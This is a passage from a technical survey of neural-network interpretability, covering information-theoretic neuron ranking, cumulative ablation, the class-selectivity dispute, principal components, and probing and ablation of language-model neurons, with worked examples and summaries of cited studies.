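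However, the score is a poor way to decide when to stop adding neurons. With n1 and n3 selected, n2 scores 1 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, although it adds nothing. Its penalty has halved because the penalty is an average over the selected neurons, and n2 overlaps with only one of the two. If 100 unrelated neurons had been selected, an exact copy of one of them would lose only a hundredth of its score.

The score also leaves something out. When S contains a single neuron s, the exact gain from adding j is

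I(T_j ; Y | T_s) = I(T_j ; Y) − I(T_j ; T_s) + I(T_j ; T_s | Y)

and the score has only the first two terms. The third is large when two neurons are more closely related for someone who knows Y. Vergara and Estévez (2013), in *A review of feature selection methods based on mutual information*, distinguish relevance and redundancy from complementarity, or synergy, which is what this term adds. Omitting it amounts to an assumption about the data. Brown, Pocock and colleagues (2012), in *Conditional Likelihood Maximisation*, examined almost two decades of selection scores by asking which assumptions of this kind each one makes.

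### Neurons that are informative only together

The minimum-redundancy score can miss an informative neuron. Let u and v be independent fair bits, and let Y be their exclusive or, which is 1 exactly when they differ. If u is already in the set, the first two terms of the exact gain from v are 0 and the third is 1, because someone who knows Y can work out v from u. The minimum-redundancy score for v omits the third term, so it is 0.

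Adding the neuron with the largest gain at each step can miss the best pair even when the gains are calculated exactly. If a third neuron, w, agrees with Y on a random 60% of inputs, it carries 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits about Y. A researcher who picks two neurons this way starts with w. After that, u and v each still have a gain of 0, so the final pair carries 0.029 bits, whereas u and v together would have carried 1 bit.

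This procedure is called greedy selection, and it has a guarantee when the gain from a neuron never increases as the set grows. A function f with this property is submodular. For any set S contained in a larger set R, and any neuron j outside R,

f(S ∪ {j}) − f(S) ≥ f(R ∪ {j}) − f(R)

A classical theorem shows that greedily choosing k neurons achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best value possible with k neurons, provided the function being maximized is submodular, equals 0 for the empty set, and never decreases when a neuron is added.

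Mutual information with Y is submodular if the activations are independent of one another given Y. This condition holds in the example with n1, n2 and n3, because Y determines all three activations. It fails for the exclusive or, where the gain from v rises from 0 to 1 bit once u is in the set. It probably fails in most real layers too. Among images that a network labels "goldfish", a neuron that responds to orange and one that responds to orange scales will still vary together. Greedy selection may work well in such a layer, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

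### Ablating a layer in order

In cumulative ablation, the experimenter starts with the full network, ranks its neurons, and ablates the first, then the first two, and so on, recording the accuracy at each step. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) did this in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, the final version of the study that supplied the definition of duplicates above. They used three separate rankings, based on entropy, mutual information with the class, and a measure of class selectivity. The class is the correct label, which matches the network's prediction only when the network is correct.

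Their measure of selectivity uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log₂ (P(t)/Q(t)), which measures how far one distribution differs from another. For a neuron with activation T it is

max over y of D( P(T | Y = y) ‖ P(T) )

A neuron scores highly if its activation for some class differs greatly from its activation in general. The score is the maximum of this divergence over all classes. Mutual information is the average, so it can't be larger than the score.

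Selectivity and mutual information can rank neurons in opposite orders. With ten equally common classes, a neuron that is on for exactly one class has a selectivity of log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits and a mutual information of 0.469 bits. A neuron that is on for exactly five classes has 1 bit of each. The first neuron identifies one class perfectly, but the second has higher mutual information because it halves the number of possible classes whether it is on or off.

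Amjad and colleagues trained networks in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer. The MNIST network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. For FashionMNIST, which contains pictures of clothing in ten classes, they used one network of the same shape and another with 20 neurons per hidden layer. For CIFAR-10, they used one network with hidden layers of 250, 500, 250 and 500 neurons, and a "funnel" with hidden layers of 1,000, 750, 500 and 250.

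They trained each design with ReLU and with sigmoid neurons, whose activations lie between 0 and 1. They also varied the training method. Some runs penalised large weights (L2 regularisation), some switched off random neurons at each step (dropout), and some combined dropout with batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training. For each combination, they trained 50 networks with different random starting weights, or 35 for CIFAR-10, and the curves show the averages.

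To estimate information, they recorded only whether a ReLU neuron was on or off, and found that finer bins made no significant difference to the results. They ablated neurons to zero from least to most informative, from most to least informative, and in random order. Ablating the least informative neurons first tests whether the top-ranked neurons that remain are sufficient, while ablating the most informative first tests whether the network can do without them.

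In the first hidden layer, the ranking often mattered a great deal. In MNIST networks with ReLU and dropout, ablating the 80 neurons (of 100) with the lowest mutual information left accuracy 21.9 percentage points higher than ablating 80 at random, while ablating the 80 with the highest left it 47.4 points lower. Keeping the 20 most informative neurons was thus about 69 points better than keeping the 20 least informative. In FashionMNIST networks with L2 regularisation, ablating the 80 least selective neurons left accuracy 15.2 points higher than random ablation, and ablating the 80 most selective left it 30.7 points lower.

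Other settings gave weaker or opposite results. In the small FashionMNIST network with dropout, removing the least selective neurons of the first layer was worse than removing neurons at random. Amjad and colleagues suggest that such a small layer has too few neurons to devote any to one class. With batch normalisation and dropout on MNIST, removing 80 neurons, starting with the least selective, was no better than removing 80 at random.

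For sigmoid neurons, the replacement value mattered. In MNIST networks with L2 regularisation and mean ablation, the ranking by mutual information still worked, with differences of about 10 points in each direction. With dropout and zero ablation, removing 80 low-entropy neurons from the first layer was 42.8 points worse than removing 80 at random, probably because some low-entropy sigmoid neurons are almost always on, so zeroing them removes a constant that the next layer relies on.

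### Reading duplication and synergy from the curves

The shape of a curve gives some idea of how a layer's neurons combine to produce the output. Suppose the next layer takes A from the larger of n1 and n2, and B from n3. In falling order, zeroing n1 leaves all 1.469 bits in the output, zeroing n2 as well leaves 0.469, and zeroing n3 leaves none. The first step removes nothing because n2 duplicates n1. If the next layer instead takes A from n2 alone, the same order gives the same curve, but because n1 is unused. Zeroing n2 before n1 distinguishes the two networks, since the first step then removes 1 bit from the output of the network that uses only n2 for A, and still removes nothing in the network that uses both.

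This matters for the second layer of the MNIST networks, where Amjad and colleagues removed the 50 lowest-ranked neurons with negligible effect. They conclude that many of the neurons are duplicates, and rule out irrelevance because the neurons have high entropy and mutual information. That argument is insufficient, since n1 has high mutual information even when it is idle. The results of removing neurons at random are better evidence. Removing 80 random neurons lowered accuracy by 28.9 points more in the first layer than in the second. If the second layer had relied on one group of neurons while the rest were idle, random removal would usually have included neurons from that group and lowered accuracy more.

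The CIFAR-10 networks show the difference between a set that is sufficient and one that is also necessary. The numbers are approximate.

| Network and hidden layer | Neurons in the layer | Top-ranked neurons that suffice | Top-ranked neurons to remove before classification fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design, L2, layer 3 | 250 | 70 | 70 |
| First design, L2, layer 4 | 500 | 100 | 250 |
| Funnel, L2, layer 4 | 250 | 30 | 70 |
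| Funnel, dropout, layer 3 | 500 | 50 | 150 |

In the first row, the network relies entirely on the same 70 neurons, and the other 180 are mostly inactive. In the second row, 100 neurons are enough for full accuracy, but the network can still classify to some extent without them. An explanation that named only those 100 would describe one way the network can reach the answer and omit others.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found signs that training can produce such copies. They trained networks on MNIST with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and used dropout to switch off 10%, 20% or 30% of the neurons. The networks kept nearly all their training accuracy until the share of ablated neurons reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, they lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on the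 true labels. Morcos and colleagues argue that a memorising network needs only enough copies to stay accurate under the dropout used in training.

Synergy is harder to recognise. In the first layer of the CIFAR-10 networks with L2 regularisation, accuracy fell almost linearly under ranked ablation, and removing neurons at random did less damage than removing them in ascending or descending order of mutual information or selectivity. Each neuron also had little information individually. Amjad and colleagues suggest that the class information exists only in combinations of neurons, as with the exclusive or. But accuracy could also fall this way if each neuron contributed a little information separately, without synergy. A direct test for synergy would require ablating neurons in pairs as well as singly.

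In the funnel's second layer, more than half of the neurons were always on, so their entropy and measured information were zero, yet ablating them reduced accuracy. The on-or-off measurement missed any information in the size of their activations. Some of the drop in accuracy may also have come from removing a constant, which mean ablation would have left in place.

A full accounting would use partial information decomposition, which splits a layer's information about the class into unique, duplicated and synergistic parts. This requires calculations on subsets of neurons, and a layer of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets. For a layer of that size, cumulative ablation requires only one score per neuron and about 100 accuracy measurements per ablation order. Amjad and colleagues therefore present it as a way to generate hypotheses with little computation.

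### The dispute over class-selective neurons

Morcos and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about selectivity. Their index compares μ_max, a neuron's average activation for the class that activates it most, with μ_rest, its average over all other classes:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

The index is 1 for a neuron that is active for only one class and 0 for a neuron that is equally active for all. The researchers zeroed one unit at a time and measured how much the test loss rose. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole image, they counted a filter's entire output as one unit.

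The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 for an MNIST network and −0.428 for an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, highly selective units were no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues found similar results when they used mutual information instead of selectivity, and concluded that methods for understanding networks through their most selective neurons may be misleading.

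Amjad and colleagues found a similar result when they ranked the neurons of both hidden layers together. In MNIST networks trained with dropout, ablating the 101 lowest-entropy neurons out of 200 left accuracy 51.2 points lower than random ablation did. First-layer neurons had lower entropy than second-layer neurons but mattered more, because the second layer depends on them and has more duplicate neurons. Ablating neurons in order of entropy therefore removed almost the entire first layer before any of the second.

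Combining neurons from different layers can reverse a correlation. In a made-up example, two first-layer neurons carry 0.1 and 0.2 bits of information, and ablating them lowers accuracy by 5 and 6 points respectively. Two second-layer neurons carry 0.6 and 0.7 bits, and ablating them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. The more informative neuron matters more within each layer, but across all four neurons, the more informative ones tend to matter less. Amjad and colleagues use this effect, called Simpson's paradox, to reconcile their results with those of Morcos and colleagues, and they advise against comparing such scores across layers.

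The paradox is real, but it can't explain the whole effect. Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation for each layer separately. In the CIFAR-10 network, it was negative mainly in the early layers and absent in later ones. If pooling the layers had caused the whole effect, the separate correlations should have been positive.

Other differences between the studies could matter. Morcos and colleagues ablated single units, so a neuron with a duplicate would have looked unimportant. Ablating neurons in falling order of information tends to remove duplicates together, since they have the same score, and this makes the whole group look important. Morcos and colleagues also normally used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks, and found that it lowered selectivity and raised mutual information. Amjad and colleagues' results with batch normalisation were inconclusive.

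The studies even define "selectivity" differently. A neuron that is on for nine of ten classes and off for the tenth has the maximum Kullback–Leibler selectivity of 3.32 bits, but scores only 0.06 on Morcos and colleagues' index. The studies agree most closely that the relation between a neuron's information and its importance depends on the layer and on how the network was trained.

Overall accuracy also hides losses in accuracy on individual classes. As Amjad and colleagues recount, Zhou and colleagues ablated the ten neurons most informative about a given class in the fifth layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and its detection rate for that class fell by more than 40% on average. Bau and colleagues ablated four of 512 channels in another classifier, and its detection rate for "ski resort" fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. With a hundred equally common classes, a 17-point loss in one of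 them lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points. An explanation usually concerns a particular prediction, so accuracy for the class involved is the more relevant measure.

In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablation can show only what a trained network relies on, not whether it needed to learn selective neurons. They therefore added a term to the training objective that rewards or penalises selectivity. According to Meta AI's summary (2020), reducing selectivity had little effect on performance and sometimes improved it, while increasing it did significant harm. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters for learning in the first epochs (passes through the training data), which may help explain why networks develop it.

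These experiments show that a network can recognise cats without a "cat" neuron, but they don't show that a network with such a neuron doesn't use it. Someone explaining an existing network's prediction needs to know whether the network uses the neuron, and ablation is still the right kind of experiment to test that.

### Neurons against principal components

Single neurons may be the wrong units to add if information is spread over many partly duplicated neurons. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) argue this for AlexNet in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*. They compare neurons with principal components, which are weighted sums of all the neurons in a layer. The first component is the direction in which the activations vary most. Each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it.

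Dey and colleagues use "completeness" to mean how accurately an explanation reflects the network's function, which differs from the definition given earlier. They first measure it as the share of the variance in a layer's activations that the chosen components or neurons account for. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, 42 principal components account for 80% of the variance. Reaching the same share takes the 2,782 highest-variance neurons, about two thirds of the layer's 4,096.

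The contrast exaggerates how many neurons an explanation would need, because variance counts each duplicate neuron again. In the example with three neurons, A has a variance of 0.25 and B has 0.09, so the total is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.59. One principal component combines n1 and n2 and has a variance of 0.5, and a second is n3, so two components account for all the variance. Among pairs of neurons, n1 and n2 account for 85% of the variance but carry only 1 bit of information, whereas n1 and n3 account for 58% and carry all 1.469 bits. In a layer of 4,096 identical neurons, it would take 3,277 of them to reach 80% of the variance, although any one would reveal the activations of all the others. A fairer test would measure how well a few chosen neurons predict the activations of the rest.

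The second measure is cumulative ablation. In most layers of AlexNet, removing the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of highest-variance neurons, which is good evidence that the main components matter to the network. But removing a component changes every neuron that contributes to it, including duplicates. In the example, removing the first component changes both n1 and n2, so it destroys A whichever of them the next layer uses. Ablating components therefore avoids the failure of single-neuron ablation with duplicates, but it does not show which neuron the network relies on.

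To test interpretability, Dey and colleagues showed 22 people pairs of visualisations. One had images arranged in the correct order along a component or neuron, and the other had the same images shuffled. Participants had to pick the one with a coherent transition. On average, they did better with components than with neurons in every layer, and the difference was largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers. The task shows that people can see a gradual change along a component, but not that they can say what the change means or keep track of 42 components, each with 4,096 weights.

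High variance doesn't guarantee relevance to the prediction either. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) proves that principal components maximise its own measure of completeness, which is based on prediction accuracy, under two assumptions it calls extremely stringent. The rest of the network must preserve distances between activations, and the network's outputs must match the correct labels exactly. Without these assumptions, the components that best reconstruct a layer need not be the ones that best preserve the predictions. A direction with little variance, such as B in the example, can determine part of the output.

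The results for AlexNet also don't carry over easily to newer methods and models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, reports that principal components did worse than most alternatives, including sparse autoencoders, in recent benchmarks for detecting concepts and for steering models. They did better than sparse autoencoders in some tests of locating where a model represents something. The survey suggests that principal components did worse partly because they must be at right angles to each other, while the features a network learns often overlap.

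## Probe-ranked neurons: information the model may not use

The rankings in the last two cases were based on neurons' information about the class, which an image classifier learns to output. Researchers who study language models often rank neurons by their information about something the model never outputs, such as whether a verb is in the past tense. A neuron may separate past from present because the model uses tense to choose words, or because the neuron responds to something else that happens to differ between the two. A ranking can't distinguish these explanations, so interventions are even more important here.

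Researchers in this area also use the word "neuron" more loosely. BERT, an early transformer from Google, represents each word after each layer as a list of 768 numbers, and researchers call each number a neuron. These neurons are positions in the residual stream, not hidden units of an MLP block.

### Three ways to rank

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, train a linear probe on all the neurons together and rank the neurons by the size of their weights. If z_i is the list of activations for word i and l_i is the word's label, the probe's weights θ minimise

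L(θ) = −Σ_i log P_θ(l_i | z_i) + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

The first term is small when the probe assigns high probability to the correct labels. The λ₁ term sets many weights to exactly zero, which leaves a short list of neurons. The λ₂ term spreads weight over neurons that vary together. For a single label, such as "past tense", the neuron with the largest absolute weight ranks first.

Neurons with identical activations lower each other's rank under this rule. Suppose the probe needs a combined weight of 1 on two such neurons. The λ₁ penalty is the same however the probe divides the weight, but the λ₂ penalty is λ₂ if one neuron has all the weight and λ₂/2 if the weight is split equally. The probe therefore gives each neuron 0.5, and both rank below an unduplicated neuron with a weight of 0.6. With ten identical neurons, each would get 0.1.

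Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, choose neurons by the probe's performance instead of its weights. They look for the set C of at most k neurons that maximises

Σ_n log p(v_n | h_n,C)

on held-out words, where v_n is the property's value for word n and h_n,C holds the activations of the neurons in C. An exact search is impractical, so they use greedy selection. With an ordinary probe, even that would be too slow. Choosing 50 of 768 neurons would mean training roughly 38,000 probes for a single property.

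Their solution is a probe that needs training only once. For each value v, they fit a multivariate normal distribution to the activations, with mean μ_v and covariance matrix Σ_v. Bayes' rule then gives

p(v | h) = p(v) · N(h; μ_v, Σ_v) / Σ_v′ p(v′) · N(h; μ_v′, Σ_v′)

Deleting the other neurons' entries from the means and covariances gives the probe for any subset of neurons. Each selection step approximates the gain in mutual information from adding a neuron to those already selected, so an exact duplicate of a selected neuron adds nothing. Across 36 languages, an average of 35 of BERT's 768 neurons gave a reasonable amount of the information about a grammatical property, and adding more brought diminishing returns. In English, two neurons largely separated past from present tense.

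The simplest ranking, called Probeless, comes from Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*. They average the activations over all words with value z to get q(z), and score neuron j by

r_j = Σ_z,z′ |q_j(z) − q_j(z′)|

For a property with two values, this method ranks neurons by the difference between their average activations for the two values, without accounting for how much the activations vary around those averages. For tense, a neuron that averages 0 for present and 2 for past, with a standard deviation of 10, outranks one that averages 0 and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, although only the second neuron reliably distinguishes the tenses.

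### Early evidence from masking and retraining

Dalvi and colleagues studied recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time. The networks were trained to translate or to predict the next word. In an English translation model, a probe using all the neurons gave 93.5% of words the right part of speech. That is only 1.9 percentage points better than giving every known word its most frequent tag, which gets 91.6% right. In two of their twelve comparisons, the probe did worse than this simple rule.

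They then masked all but 10% of the neurons. The probe's accuracy was 69.8% with the top-ranked 10% and 15.8% with the bottom-ranked 10%. When they trained a new probe on each group alone, accuracy rose to 89.1% for the top group and 80.6% for the bottom group. The bottom-ranked neurons therefore had much of the information, but the original probe had put little weight on them.

To test whether the model uses its top-ranked neurons, Dalvi and colleagues zeroed them and measured translation quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a reference translation. For comparison, they also ranked neurons by how closely each correlated with some neuron in a separately trained model. Zeroing the top 50 neurons in that ranking (2.5% of the total) lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 0.5. Zeroing the neurons that the probes ranked highest had an effect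 between these two.

So the translation model does not depend most on the neurons that best reveal parts of speech. We can infer little from this about what the model uses those neurons for. Zeroing a neuron for verb tense might change the ending of every verb but lower BLEU only slightly, and BLEU might fall sharply for reasons unrelated to grammar.

### Separating the probe from the ranking

Researchers had usually judged a ranking by giving its top k neurons to the same probe that produced the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov objected that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe, so they tested every ranking with both the linear and the Gaussian probe.

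Their main model was a multilingual version of BERT. Each configuration combined one of 13 grammatical properties, one of nine languages and one of three layers (2, 7 or 12). There were only 156 configurations because not every property applies in every language. For each configuration, they used seven rankings: the three described above, the same three in reverse, and a random order. They paired each ranking with each of two probes, which gave 14 combinations, each using up to 150 neurons.

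In almost half of the configurations, the top-ranked neurons gave better accuracy than random ones, and random ones did better than the bottom-ranked, as expected. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. In one group of these configurations, the Gaussian probe did better with random or even bottom-ranked neurons than the linear probe did with its own top-ranked ones. In another group, the linear probe had the same advantage over the Gaussian one, whose accuracy sometimes fell below that of always guessing the most common value.

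The Gaussian probe also succeeded partly by memorising words. Antverg and Belinkov gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the probes to predict it, which a probe can do only by remembering individual words. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task (this is unrelated to the class selectivity of the previous section). Beyond a certain number of neurons, the linear probe had higher selectivity than the Gaussian probe in every configuration. Memorisation helps most with parts of speech, where a few pronouns and determiners account for many of the examples.

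Using one probe for all the rankings gives a cleaner comparison. With small sets of neurons, the linear probe was more accurate using the Gaussian ranking than its own, but with larger sets its own ranking did better. Greedy selection considers a smaller share of the possible sets as k grows, and the Gaussian method also tends to miss informative neurons whose activations aren't normally distributed. Probeless usually came third.

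### Changing the neurons inside the model

In their second test, Antverg and Belinkov changed the ranked neurons while the model ran, without using probes, in English, Spanish and French. They did not hide any words, so the model's task was to return the word it was given. "Use" here therefore means use in reproducing a visible word, which is narrower than use in general language modelling.

Zeroing the neurons revealed very little, because in most configurations the error rate stayed the same after zeroing about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in the later layers. When errors did appear, the model mostly produced common words or stray punctuation, and the results barely differed between rankings.

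They had more success with what they call translation, in the geometric sense of moving a point. To turn a word with value z into one with value z′, they changed each of the top k neurons by

h_j ← h_j + α_j · (q_j(z′) − q_j(z))

where α_j falls from 8 for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest. They counted a prediction as a success if it kept the word's dictionary form but changed the property. With tense, turning "makes" into "made" is a success, but turning it into "prepared" is not. For Spanish gender in layer 2, translating the top 50 Probeless neurons changed 49% of the predictions, and 37% of all predictions were successes. Zeroing the same neurons gave an error rate of 1% and no successes.

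As they changed more neurons, the success rate rose and then levelled off. The table gives the rate at that point and the number of neurons changed, for several properties in the last layer.

| Property | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% with 60 | 41% with 120 | 46% with 30 |
| English number | 11% with 130 | 4% with 60 | 17% with 110 |
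| Spanish number | 23% with 150 | 16% with 140 | 40% with 80 |
| Spanish gender | 26% with 130 | 16% with 110 | 35% with 60 |
| French number | 7% with 110 | 11% with 150 | 33% with 120 |

Probeless was usually the best ranking here and the Gaussian ranking usually the worst, although Probeless had usually been the worst with probes. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that encoded information and used information overlap but are not the same, and that Probeless tends to select neurons the model uses. The pattern was weaker in XLM-R, another multilingual model. For English tense in layer 7 of XLM-R, the linear ranking reached 34% and Probeless only 9%.

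The comparison has a flaw like the one they found in earlier work. The size of each change is proportional to the difference between two averages, and Probeless ranks neurons by that difference. For a property with two values, no other choice of k neurons gives a larger total change. Probeless may therefore do better partly because the experimenters changed its neurons more. The flaw also helps explain why changing the bottom-ranked neurons had no effect, since their averages hardly differ, so the formula barely changes them. A fairer test would make the total change equal for all the rankings.

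A multiplier of 8 is also large. A multiplier of 1 would move a neuron's activation on an average present-tense word to its past-tense average, so 8 may push the activation far outside its normal range. The experiment shows convincingly that these neurons can control the output, but it is weaker evidence that the model relies on them without intervention.

The general distinction does not depend on this experiment. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) measures both sides of it for single components of attention heads. The effect of ablating component j is

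Δ(j) = average over inputs x of [ log p(y* | x) − log p(y* | x, with j set to 0) ]

where y* is the correct answer. The other measure, information gain, is the mutual information between a label for the input and the component's activation, sorted into eight bins. The model's output plays no part in it, so the two measures can disagree, as they do for the idle neuron n1 in the earlier example.

### Agreement between methods

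Without a list of the correct neurons, it is hard to say which ranking is best. Accuracy is a poor guide, both because probes can memorise and because a probe can do well with almost any neurons if it has enough of them. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) trained probes for parts of speech on 100 BERT neurons. The probes reached 92% accuracy with random neurons and between 95% and 98% with the neurons that four ranking methods chose.

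They propose to score each method by its agreement with the others. If S₁ and S₂ are the top neurons of two methods, their overlap is

o = |S₁ ∩ S₂| / |S₁ ∪ S₂|

Two lists of equal length that share 42% of their neurons have an overlap of about 0.27. A method's first score is its average overlap with every other method. The second score, NeuronVote, also uses the order of the neurons in each list. Each method gives more points to neurons nearer the top of its list, and the neurons with the most points form a consensus list. A method's NeuronVote score is the overlap between its own list and the consensus list.

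Fan and colleagues compared six methods on three models, using the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons from layers 1, 6 and 12. For parts of speech in BERT, Probeless had the highest NeuronVote score, at 0.532. The linear ranking of Dalvi and colleagues scored 0.514, the Gaussian ranking 0.169, and a random list 0.021. Probeless and the linear ranking shared up to 66% of their top neurons, even though Probeless uses averages instead of the trained probe that the linear ranking uses.

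Such agreement is evidence that the neurons vary with the property and that the result isn't a quirk of one algorithm. But all six methods use only activations and labels. None of them changes an activation and checks the output, so their agreement isn't evidence that the model uses the neurons. All six could give a high rank to an unused duplicate such as n1.

Agreement between methods can even favour a worse selection. Because greedy selection skips duplicates, its list may contain more information yet overlap less with lists from methods that score neurons one at a time. This could account for some of the Gaussian ranking's low score, although Fan and colleagues point to its tendency to memorise. They also acknowledge that similar methods can form a "lobby" that outweighs the rest. That is a real risk in their comparison, because three of the six methods are the same linear probe with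 different penalties.

### Refitting the probe after an ablation

Ablation seems to offer a way out. If a probe has found where the model stores a property, the experimenter can delete that information and check whether the model still works. Many studies delete the probe's direction, which is the weighted combination of neurons that the probe reads. If w is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new activations are

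h′ = h − (h · w) w

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tests whether ablation removes the information at all by training a new probe on the ablated activations. Jiang tested 60 small networks, with four training runs for each combination of five architectures and three tasks. Each network had four layers of 128 channels. The architectures were a transformer, two versions of Mamba (which updates a running memory as it processes the input), and two kinds of recurrent network. Each network learned to track one of three things: whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even (parity), the combined result of a series of rearrangements of three items, or the current depth of nested brackets.

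In 58 of the 60, the new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. Jiang explains this with an example in which two neurons both equal the target y, so h = (y, y). A probe that reads only the first neuron has the direction (1, 0), and deleting that direction leaves (0, y). The original probe now fails, but a new one can read y from the second neuron just as accurately. If the model reads the first neuron, its accuracy collapses, and if it reads the second, its accuracy doesn't change. Neither outcome tests whether the model needs y.

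The size of the effect therefore can't show whether the model needs the information. For bracket depth, deleting the direction reduced the model's accuracy by close to a third, while the new probe did as well as before. For the other two tasks, the loss was between 0% and 4.9%. Earlier results from Dalvi and colleagues suggested the same problem, since their retrained probes recovered most of the parts of speech from neurons that the first probe had ranked last.

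Jiang recommends iterative nullspace projection, which earlier researchers developed to erase a property from a representation. The experimenter trains a probe, deletes its direction, trains another on what remains, and continues until no linear probe does better than chance. The experimenter then deletes all the collected directions from the running model. Deleting many directions does damage whatever they contain, so Jiang also deletes a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. The measure of damage is

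relative drop = (original accuracy − ablated accuracy) / (original accuracy − chance accuracy)

The table gives averages for five of the fifteen combinations of network and task. Jiang stopped after 100 directions if the probes were still performing above chance.

| Task and network | Layer | Directions deleted | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Relative drop | Relative drop, random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
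| Parity, Mamba-2 | 4 | 66 | 52% (50%) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Mamba | 4 | 72 | 51% (50%) | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Parity, LSTM (recurrent) | 4 | 100 | 86% (50%) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Rearrangements, transformer | 4 | 96 | 19% (17%) | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| Brackets, transformer | 1 | 100 | 31% (9%) | 0.93 | 0.59 |

For parity and rearrangements, nine of the ten combinations had a relative drop of at least 0.78, whereas the drop for random subspaces was at most 0.04. Jiang concludes that representations that appeared unused when single directions were ablated account for most of the task performance.

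That is a fair criticism of single-direction ablation, but the large drops are less surprising than they look. In eight of the ten combinations, Jiang erased the information at the last layer, and the target was the label that the network had learned to output. Little more than the output layer comes after that point, and it is normally linear, so if no linear probe can read the label there, the output layer can hardly produce it. These combinations are most useful as a calibration, because the network almost certainly needs the label at that layer, yet deleting one direction had suggested that it didn't.

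The bracket task is a better test of necessity because Jiang intervened in earlier layers. Deleting any 100 of the 128 directions ruins the network, so the comparison has to delete fewer. Deleting 32 directions caused a relative drop of 0.83 in the transformer, compared with 0.04 for a random subspace of the same size. The results were less clear for the two recurrent networks, where deleting random subspaces of that size caused drops of 0.28 and 0.14.

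The LSTM in the table fails the refit test because a new probe could still decode parity with 86% accuracy when the network had lost nearly all of its advantage over chance. As with a single direction, the damage shows that the network depends on something in the deleted subspace, but parity information remained after the deletion. Erasure was even harder in two larger pretrained models with 768 channels, where only 4 of 16 runs reached chance within 256 directions. In those models, the relative drops on parity were 0.71 and 0.89, compared with 0.02 and 0.01 for random subspaces.

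Even complete erasure removes only what a linear probe can read. Jiang cites work in which researchers made a property unreadable to one nonlinear probe, but a different kind could still recover it. One of the Mamba networks trained on parity may show the same problem. After Jiang deleted 23 directions, a new probe's accuracy was 51.4%, but the network's own accuracy had not fallen. Since this was the last layer, the output stage presumably used some trace of parity that linear probes miss. Random subspaces are also an imperfect control, because they match the deleted directions in number but not in the other information they carry. Controls matched by content, as in the *Lion King* case below, are stricter.

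### Random networks as a baseline

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain whose signals appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some were bound to give positive results by chance.

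*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) tests a BERT model with random weights. A probe trained on the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews could predict whether a review was positive with better-than-chance accuracy. Several individual components of the activations also correlated with the answer at the 5% level. Those correlations are no longer significant after correcting for multiple tests, but the probe succeeds for a different reason. Random layers scramble the input without erasing it, so "excellent" and "awful" still produce different activations, and the probe itself can learn the difference.

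The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis again on B randomised networks. If T_obs is the result for the trained network, such as the accuracy of a probe, and T_b is the result for random network b, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks with T_b ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or just under 0.01. If seven match it, p is 8/101, or about 0.08. Twenty random networks are enough to get p below 0.05 if none matches, and the test doesn't require retraining the model under study.

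The baseline made a large difference in three experiments:

- For the sentiment of film reviews, probes on every layer of trained BERT easily beat guessing, but no layer was significantly better than the random networks. The gap did grow in the later layers.
- For parts of speech, only the middle layers were significantly better.
- For the latitude and longitude of places, a probe on the word embeddings of Pythia-160M, a small language model, already explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers after the embeddings reduced this to about 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than that, so training had added some geographical structure.

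This test measures whether training made the property easier to read from the layer than it already was from the input. A layer that fails may still contain the property, and the model may still use it, since a model could rely heavily on information that was already in the input. Passing the test shows that training improved the encoding, but not whether the later layers use it.

For rankings of neurons, a random rotation of the activations, another baseline on the paper's list, seems more useful. A rotation preserves everything a linear probe can read from the whole layer but changes how the information is divided among neurons. If 35 neurons are enough in the original model but many more are needed after the rotation, the model concentrates the property in a few neurons. If 35 are still enough, the neurons the ranking picked in the original model don't concentrate the property any more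 than those picked after a random rotation.

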